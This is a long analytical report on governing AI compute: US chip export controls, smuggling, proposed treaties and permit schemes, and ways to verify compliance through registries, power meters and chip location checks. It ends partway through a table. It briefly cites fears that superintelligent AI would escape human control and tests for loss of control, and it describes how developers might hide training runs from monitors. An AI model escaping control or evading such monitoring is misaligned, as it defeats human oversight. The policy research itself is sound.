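An export control forbids certain sales unless the seller has a licence. The US Commerce Department decides which AI chips need a licence mainly by a performance score. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 16,000. The department also considers a chip's performance per square millimetre of silicon, because a buyer could otherwise combine many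 small chips into one powerful processor.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on where it is going and who owns the buyer. A chip that needs no licence for Germany may need one for China. Since 2023, the rules have also covered buyers elsewhere whose parent company is based in China, so a Chinese company can't avoid them by having its Singapore subsidiary place the order.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and they may never enter the United States. American law still applies to them through the "foreign direct product rule", which covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant that relies on American equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory relies on such equipment, so TSMC must follow American rules when it makes advanced chips for a Chinese customer.

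People who deliberately violate American export controls face up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a sale. If a foreign company is beyond the reach of American courts, the department can put it on the Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell it American technology. No international arrangement on AI has a sanction as strong as these.

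The United States relies on allies to control exports of some chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted further chipmaking equipment after American pressure. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of sensitive goods, but they decide by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. Each state also applies the lists through its own law. The United States therefore made the rules on AI chips itself and persuaded a few key suppliers to match parts of them.

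### How the controls changed from 2022 to 2026

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was about as fast as the H100 at AI work but had slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of connection speed, lowered the score limit to 2,400 for some densely built chips and extended the controls to more than 40 other countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just below 2,400.

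| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Connection speed | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 16,000 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 16,000 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

Nvidia's H20 chip was slow at training but had fast memory, which made it good at running finished models. US export rules scored chips on processing power alone, so they did not account for that advantage. In December 2024 the Commerce Department also put controls on high-bandwidth memory, and in April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China.

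In January 2025, a week before he left office, Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of these controls. It would have divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies would have faced few limits on chips, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, would have remained largely cut off. Most other countries, including Kenya and EU members such as Poland and Portugal, would each have had a quota through 2027 for chips with a combined performance score of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders would not have counted towards the quota, and governments could have negotiated for more. The largest American cloud companies could have exceeded the quotas only if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the first group.

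The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for 25 percent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications to sell such chips case by case. It had previously expected to refuse them.

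American policy changed direction again in November 2026, when Washington tightened restrictions on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to better relations between the United States and China, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left their dispute over chips unresolved. These reversals show a weakness of rules that one government makes alone. A data centre takes about two years to build, and in that time its owner may face several different American policies without any right to be consulted.

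### Have the controls worked?

The controls seem to have made compute scarcer in China. Its share of the world's AI compute is small and falling, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But some of the fall in China's share must come from the American building boom, which would have reduced it even if Chinese purchases had grown steadily.

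China's government has also limited imports, as the stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong suggests. It wants Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and American controls may have strengthened that preference. Nvidia argues that it has lost the Chinese market to competitors because of the controls. Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and that its factories still lack the best lithography machines. There is better evidence about how much compute China has than about how much it would have had without the controls.

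Smuggling has weakened chip export controls but has not eliminated their effect. Even Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's share of the world's AI compute to only about 13 percent. That is somewhat reassuring if the goal is to preserve a large American lead. A rule meant to keep dangerous amounts of compute from a particular laboratory would need to be much tighter, because a few tens of thousands of chips can be enough for a large training run.

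Smugglers typically buy through companies in other countries and lie about the goods or their destination. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Buyers can also deceive the chip's manufacturer. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon from TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC then cut off another Chinese customer whose order had matched the part.

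Companies also have legal alternatives to smuggling. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 rule. ByteDance rents Oracle's chips outside China, and the controls mostly cover shipping chips, not using them remotely. A rented chip gives the United States more control than a smuggled one, because Oracle can end the service.

### What the rules do about infrastructure and concentration

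Only two of the arrangements in the first table, Pax Silica and the export controls, deal mainly with infrastructure. Pax Silica has no binding duties, and one government can rewrite the export controls at will. China used similar power further up the supply chain in 2025, when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs and deliveries to the United States and other countries fell, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The countries that already own scarce parts of the infrastructure therefore hold most of the binding control over it, and they use that control against each other.

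None of the arrangements limits how much compute a company or country may own. The export controls may increase concentration between countries, because they restrict China, the second-largest owner. The United States and China have customs-based shares of 72 and 10 percent, which contribute 72² + 10², or 5,284 points, to the concentration index. If, for example, China had been able to buy another 10 percent of the total and the United States had that much less, they would contribute 62² + 20², or 4,244 points. Any shift from the largest owner to a much smaller one would lower the index.

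The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have gone further by writing concentration into law. Its quotas limited how much compute companies could place in most countries, to keep the largest share in the United States and among its allies. If Kenya's government had wanted a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it would have had to negotiate with Washington or find an approved American cloud company to build it. Kenya can object to such a rule in the UN Dialogue but cannot change it there.

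## What would a treaty or agency for AI compute do?

Some researchers want to turn American control over chip sales into an agreed rule, so that every country knows what it has to do to get chips. Others would cap the size of training runs, pause development when a model looks dangerous, or put a price on compute. None of these schemes is in force.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield starts with national law. A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would notify its government. In later phases it would also submit a risk assessment and might eventually need approval, as rocket launches do. The data centre would report how it uses its chips, and regulators could hold back a finished model that failed independent tests. Companies that refused oversight could not accumulate large numbers of chips. The proposal built on the notification duty in Biden's executive order, which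 no longer applies.

An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that states apply them. At first, the government institutes that already test AI models would agree on methods. Later, the agency would compare companies' promises with independent findings, monitor data centres remotely and finally send inspectors. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors might only examine randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

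The Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the agency's findings by having members export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency had certified. A registry would track each chip from factory to scrapping, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Belfield thinks that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry. The agreement needs few member states, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

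The last institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build the largest training clusters together. Belfield expected such clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. He used the F-35 fighter program as a template, since allies share its costs while the United States leads. The clusters would be in the United States, and the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners. If a pilot succeeded, the project would get the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively. Partner countries would use the finished AI models over a network or run licensed copies.

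### One country's path through the scheme

Suppose that Kestria, an imaginary country without a chip industry, wants a data centre with 100,000 chips as fast as the H100. At their rated speed, these could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Kestria's parliament therefore passes a law on large training runs and sets up a regulator. Kestria then joins the agency, whose staff examine the law and whether the regulator can apply it. Once they certify Kestria, Nvidia may ship the chips. Each chip is listed in the registry under its own number, and the data centre begins to send usage reports.

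Two years later, inspectors check 60 racks at random. If the operator has tampered with 5 percent of all racks, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one tampered rack. The inspectors find disabled monitoring equipment and machine records that don't match the usage reports, so someone may have trained a large model in secret.

The agency withdraws its certificate and members stop shipping chips. The chips already in Kestria keep working, unless they need a regularly renewed digital licence, which Belfield lists as an option for future chips. Without such a licence, the penalty takes effect slowly, as Kestria's equipment falls behind. The world's rated compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that pace a country that bought no chips would lose more than 60 percent of its share in twelve months. If Kestria repairs the monitoring and satisfies the inspectors,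 members can resume sales, though Kestria still has the model it trained.

Kestria accepts inspections because it needs other countries' chips. The scheme has much less power over the United States, where the largest training runs take place. If inspectors found the same violation in Texas, the other members would have to cut off supplies to the country that leads the agreement and that several of them rely on for defence.

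The other difficulty is that an agency without China could not reassure its members about what Chinese developers were doing. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general rivalry, Chinese objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage. Belfield replies that the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips.

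### A cap on training and a coordinated pause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, fear that AI substantially smarter than humans would escape human control and cause extinction. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP.

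The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. In 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored owner would struggle to complete a banned run. But the same chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the limit is much less effective against unapproved runs of intermediate size.

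The United States and China would initially form the treaty's executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Only members could have large numbers of AI chips. A government that broke the rules, or a country outside the treaty that tried to build superintelligence, would face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could take other steps to disrupt the project. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. This might take decades.

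Better algorithms would undermine a fixed cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP does at the start, which is more than GPT-4's training used. The researchers therefore propose also banning research that makes general AI systems more capable. This ban is probably the hardest part of their proposal to accept and to enforce, since a government can count chips more easily than it can tell which mathematical ideas someone is working on. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a cap without such a ban would only delay the danger.

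Supporters of caps disagree about where to set them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. The lowest would have covered even GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent story. Some of these thresholds trigger oversight and others a ban, but the range also reflects how little anyone knows about how much training makes a model dangerous.

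The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends a less restrictive deal called Plan A. In its scenario *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor reports that the group wants the two countries to pause frontier research while the industry prepares for safe development. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to arms control. Each country could take its time on safety without fearing that the other would cut corners to get ahead.

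### A pause that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which government AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and test every model above it, starting during training. The institutes would look for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and for signs that people could lose control of the model. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. Otherwise, training could continue.

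The treaty can only be as effective as its tests. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but one that answers them well may not be much help either. Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to design tests that are reliable and cover every serious danger.

Their proposal is also unclear about what should happen when the results are inconclusive. It says institutes should be convinced the risk is acceptable, which suggests that training should pause while they are in doubt. But it requires a pause only when they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that training continues. Doubtful cases may be the most common, so negotiators would have to decide whether training should pause in those cases.

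A national institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so other governments would have to accept its findings. American officials would then judge American models and Chinese officials would judge Chinese ones, and both would have a reason to be lenient if they feared their country would fall behind. Scholefield and colleagues suggest international inspections to reduce suspicion, but leave enforcement to each state.

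They favour attracting members with trade and a share of AI's benefits. They cite research that found treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. In one proposal they discuss, members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not meet common standards.

### A price on compute

Governments could also make large-scale compute more expensive. They could set the price with a tax and let companies decide how much to use, or cap the total with permits that companies can trade, in which case the price would depend on demand. The EU has used permits for carbon emissions since 2005. It issued too many at first and the price collapsed, but it later tightened the cap. Emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by about 47 percent, though other climate policies have contributed.

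Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes permits for high-stakes training runs, adjusted for risk. Suppose a permit for 10¹⁸ FLOP costs one dollar. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would normally need $100 million of permits. If independent evaluators gave a developer with strong safeguards a multiplier of 0.5, it would pay $50 million. A careless developer with a multiplier of 2 would pay $200 million. Auditors would check runs at random, and penalties would rise for repeated violations. If auditors caught one cheat in five, the fine for avoiding a $100 million payment would have to exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable.

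The harm from a given amount of compute depends on what people use it for, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* lists harms that a tax might target, including higher electricity prices, lost jobs, cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, and explains why they are hard to measure.

When firms replace workers with AI, for instance, governments bear part of the cost through lost payroll taxes and higher spending on social support, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The amount of compute used is a poor measure of that cost. Christoph's risk multiplier is meant to make the price better reflect the danger, but it relies on the same immature tests as the conditional treaty.

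A price on compute can also drive data centres abroad. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) raises this objection to a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly at full power would pay about $46 million a year, roughly 2 percent of what the Carnegie Endowment's model data centre earns in its first year at full capacity. The tax might therefore matter only where two sites are otherwise about equally attractive.

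Plan A would limit growth instead of setting a fixed total. Participating countries would cap annual growth in the production of compute and robots at fourfold and auction tradable permits. Capacity additions grow only about 2.5-fold a year, so the limit on compute would have no effect yet, but it would matter if AI and robots greatly sped up construction, as the scenario assumes. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary that quotes the plan, gives the American cap for 2032 as 5 billion H100-equivalents, 250 times the world's total at the end of 2025.

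### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | Duty | Inspector | Penalty | Reason to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification and chip denial | Training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | States regulate large runs to a common standard | National regulators and an international agency | No new advanced chips | Access to chips |
| Training cap | Run above 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100s together | Approval up to 10²⁴ FLOP, no runs above it | American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Access to chips and protection from superintelligence |
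| Conditional treaty | Run above a threshold set by safety institutes | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Safety institutes and accredited private auditors | Pause enforced by the state | Trade and shared benefits |
| Risk-weighted permits | High-stakes training run | Buy permits according to compute and risk | Independent evaluators and random auditors | Escalating penalties | Auction revenue and mutual recognition of audits |

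### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, ties exports of nuclear material and equipment to the agency's safeguards. The treaty has 191 parties, but it has not stopped every new nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew. A similar record would be tolerable for an AI treaty meant to make reckless training rare, but even one failure would be unacceptable to Scher and colleagues, who think a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

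Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce and hard to make, and they have even fewer suppliers. Belfield notes that each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Taiwan's unusual status need not prevent inspections, because Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

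Inspectors can also visit declared data centres much as they visit declared nuclear plants. Undeclared sites are harder to find. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need more than 100 megawatts of electricity, which is difficult to hide, but sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. The nuclear model therefore suits a high threshold like Belfield's better than a limit of 16 chips. The inspection technology is also less mature than it is for nuclear plants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the devices a treaty most needs are the furthest from ready.

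AI also improves much faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after it was founded. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year for thirteen years, one H100 could do in 17 hours what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. That rate may not last, but an AI agency would have to revise its thresholds constantly. Rapid improvement would, however, make chip denial more effective, because stockpiled chips would soon be outdated.

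Civilian and dangerous uses are also harder to separate for AI chips than for nuclear fuel. Reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb, and inspectors can measure how enriched it is, whereas the same AI chip can summarise a patient's file or train a dangerous model. Chips in ordinary computers could also help train one, though Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government would need 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers and could not gather them secretly. Under Plan A, permits or redesigned chips would be considered if production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level.

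Private companies own most AI compute, whereas governments owned most of the sensitive nuclear plants when the IAEA began. An inspector in a data centre may see trade secrets and customers' data. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing such secrets. A stolen model is also harder to recover than stolen uranium, because a thief can copy it.

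### Effects on structural concentration

None of these designs limits how much compute a company or country may own. The conditional treaty deals only with dangerous models. The training cap would make huge clusters less useful for building new models, but their owners could still rent them out to run existing models. The cap would also give the United States and China, which already have the most compute, a veto over everyone else's large training runs.

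Belfield's agency would promote access to AI, but the joint project would increase concentration. Belfield acknowledges that this project would reduce the frontier from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Allied governments would gain some influence over it, but customers would have fewer independent developers to choose from.

Permits could reduce concentration or preserve it, depending on how governments distribute them. In some carbon markets, companies get free permits in proportion to their past emissions. If every owner of compute got permits for 90 percent of its past use, each would keep the same share of the total, so the concentration index would not change. An auction would favour companies with the most money. Bornstein and Bedi argue that permits for running models would help small companies, which could sell the permits they save through efficiency. But they report that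 Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, so the largest companies may have the most permits to sell.

Auction revenue can spread some of the gains. Christoph would spend it partly on evaluation and auditing in countries that lack them, and Plan A would pay citizens a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that under Plan A a small group would still own the compute and only the proceeds would be widely shared. If each state paid only its own citizens, a country with few permits to auction would have little to pay out.

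Governments could also limit how many permits one company may hold, as telecoms regulators often do when they auction radio frequencies. A limit of 15 percent would have affected Google and Microsoft at the end of 2025. It would not have reduced the American share, because other American companies could have bought the permits those two gave up. Reducing that share would take a separate quota for each country, and *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the division between countries will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

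## Could compliance with compute rules be checked?

Treaty proposals for AI compute assume that someone can find out how much compute a developer has used. Governments currently rely mostly on what developers report. Ansari finds that neither the EU's AI Act nor Biden's revoked executive order came with an independent technical check on the training compute that companies report.

Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their operators declare. They would also have to find any large group of undeclared chips. A camera in a server hall helps with known data centres but is useless for finding hidden ones.

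Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how ready they are. "Deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" means only engineering work remains, and "requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings reflect Ansari's own reading of published research, so secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

| What inspectors observe | Readiness | Main source of error | What it exposes |
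|---|---|---|---|
| Trade data and chip registries | Deployable for trade data, near-term for registries | Forged papers, resales, chips sold before the registry began | Who bought how many chips |
| Power use | Deployable for finding large sites, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy users of electricity look similar | A site's activity hour by hour |
| Data centres, in person | Deployable | Staged visits, changes between visits | Equipment, layout, possibly customers' data |
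| Cloud customer records | Deployable for billing data, near-term for identity checks | Companies' own data centres, jobs divided among providers | Customers' identities and how much they compute |
| Chip location | Near-term | Network delays, tampering | Roughly where each chip is |
| Operations counted or limited by the chip | Requires R&D | Tampering by an owner who has the chip in hand | Possibly details of the model |

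### Sales records and registries

A registry like the one Belfield proposes could cover nearly all new chips because so few factories can make them, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). If tracking failed, governments could halt production at those factories.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI's ownership data do not link about 22 percent of the world's compute to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace much of it with more work, but that about a million H100-equivalents might still have no known owner.

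*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks on invoices and shipping documents as having low effectiveness, because people can forge the documents and chips often pass through many small resellers. It gives a high rating to random return requests, which export authorities do not yet use. An authority would pick a chip from the registry and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already remove chips that fail, so the extra work would be small. But embassy staff would have to recognise a counterfeit, and a returned chip would not show how its owner had used it.

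### How visibility falls with size

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Its chips are rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but reach only 40 percent of that in practice. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations and the run needs about 32,000 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run needs about 45 megawatts.

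A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth as much of everything. A patient developer can also use fewer chips for longer.

| Training run | Duration | Chips | Power | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | Probably |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years | 4,000 | 5.5 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 years | 400 | 0.6 MW | Probably not |

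The last column is based on an image-recognition test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt data centre may need rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a small building, while a 1-megawatt one can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel.

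Four missed sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies probably have better images. But the test did not involve deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined operator might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 45-megawatt example. If one country held all of the million chips without a known owner, it would have enough for about 30 runs of that size at once.

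Smaller sites are also harder to identify because more data centres resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Even a clear picture of a large data centre doesn't show whether it is being used to train a model, answer users' questions or mine cryptocurrency.

### What electricity meters can add

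Electricity companies have experience finding hidden users. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility BC Hydro looked for gaps between the power entering each part of its network and the power recorded by its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

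Many of those growers probably used about as much power as a small group of AI chips. Parshall estimates that sixteen H100s need about 26 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, which is roughly what 20 American homes use. The chips also run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power after closing. Parshall therefore expects a utility to notice a group of chips that has its own meter. If the chips share a meter with a much larger business, the utility probably can't detect them, and somebody has to visit the site.

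At a declared data centre, a power meter may also show whether the chips are training a model or running one. During training, chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Running a model produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated both patterns and tested a program that follows the training rhythm even when it drifts. From five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs whose operator wasn't hiding them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

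A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate an innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms daily. Judging a whole day of readings at once works better. Kimpson and colleagues found that this caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised by the best method they tried, with false alarms in 0.1 percent of cases. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed for training roughly two to four times. However, the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm.

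Electricity meter readings reveal nothing about a model's contents, which should make metering easier for companies to accept. The readings reveal more about small customers. For example, Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of heavy users to help find cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued.

### Inspectors and cloud records

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in, but that most of the more technical methods still need years of research.

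Inspectors can be misled if they only read labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that were already gone. They recommend that inspectors check that machines run and confirm the identity of the people who show them around.

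Counting chips does not reveal what they have computed, so researchers propose that operators log every job and inspectors check whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a forbidden run. For example, a data centre with 10,000 of the chips in the example above can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If inspectors confirm how 97 percent of its chip time was used, the remaining 3 percent is enough for slightly less than 10²⁴ operations, far below a threshold of 10²⁶.

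Inspectors could check a computing job by rerunning part of it and comparing the results. This requires the developer's code, data and model, so the rerun would have to happen on computers that both sides trust not to leak them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such computers among the things that still need to be built. Another approach is to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for this, but so far only as a schematic design.

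Cloud companies already know much of what a regulator would ask for, because they bill customers by type of chip and hours of use. Software can also predict from power and network data whether a job is training a model. Ansari cites a test in which it was right 95 percent of the time, but the customers in that test had no reason to disguise their work.

That accuracy could still produce many false alarms, because large training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are large training runs and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind of job. It would catch 95 of the runs but also flag 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. A regulator could use the software to choose which customers to question, but not to prove a violation. Cloud records also leave out companies that train models in their own data centres, as Google does.

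Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies can supply evidence that machines miss, and three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe rely on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Functions built into chips

A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. A signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because a busy network also causes delays. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or storage, and someone who interferes with the network or the server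 could falsify the result.

Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have tried a simple version on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own version for its newer Blackwell chips. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some protection against smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

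In November 2026 Congress was considering whether to add the Chip Security Act to its annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version passed by a House committee would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of location checks, and would not require the inspections to be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could move chips beforehand.

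Counting or limiting a chip's operations is much harder. H100s already count the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to falsify the count. One alternative is a separate processor in a sealed case that monitors the chip and erases its secret keys if anyone opens the case. Another is a renewable digital licence, which Belfield lists. If the licence expires, the chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed.

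Ansari cites an estimate that such functions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Most chips already in use would lack them. No design is likely to stop a government with a specialised laboratory from altering a few chips, but altering thousands would be very expensive. Ansari therefore recommends protection that leaves visible evidence of tampering, as the seals on nuclear equipment do. A hidden weakness added at the factory is a more serious danger, because it could affect every chip of that type.

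A chip that reports only how many operations it has performed gives away few secrets, but one that reports snapshots of a model in training could reveal the model. Licences raise a different objection, because whoever issues them can switch off another country's data centres. A country that worries about losing its cloud services to an American sanction is unlikely to welcome chips that need these licences unless several governments must approve a shutdown. Researchers have suggested requiring joint approval but have not worked out the details.

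### Why single training runs are a weak target

Much of the harm from AI comes from running models that already exist. The hackers in CrowdStrike's report used finished models, so a perfect count of new training runs would not have stopped them. Developers can also improve a finished model without a large run, either by using more compute for each answer or by training it further on a particular task, which Ansari says typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 1 percent is 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 320 of the chips in the example could complete in 90 days.

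Monitoring how people use models would be far more intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan users' prompts and models' answers for forbidden research. Since running a model takes relatively few chips, the method would give high confidence in compliance only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. It would therefore also scan private material unrelated to AI research, such as a patient's file that a clinic wants summarised.

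Developers can also split a run between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the developer then combines the results. Splitting a run once required extremely fast connections, but Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, and nobody has shown publicly that the method can match training in the largest data centres. Split training weakens one of the simpler proposals, which is to restrict the connections between groups of chips so that they can run models but not train them together.

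Splitting a run across more sites makes each site harder to detect but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Parshall considers a developer in the United States that spreads a run over groups of 16 chips hidden among larger businesses, and calculates how many random visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years. About 235,000 businesses use enough electricity to hide such a group.

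| Training run | Hidden sites | Visits per year |
|---|---|---|
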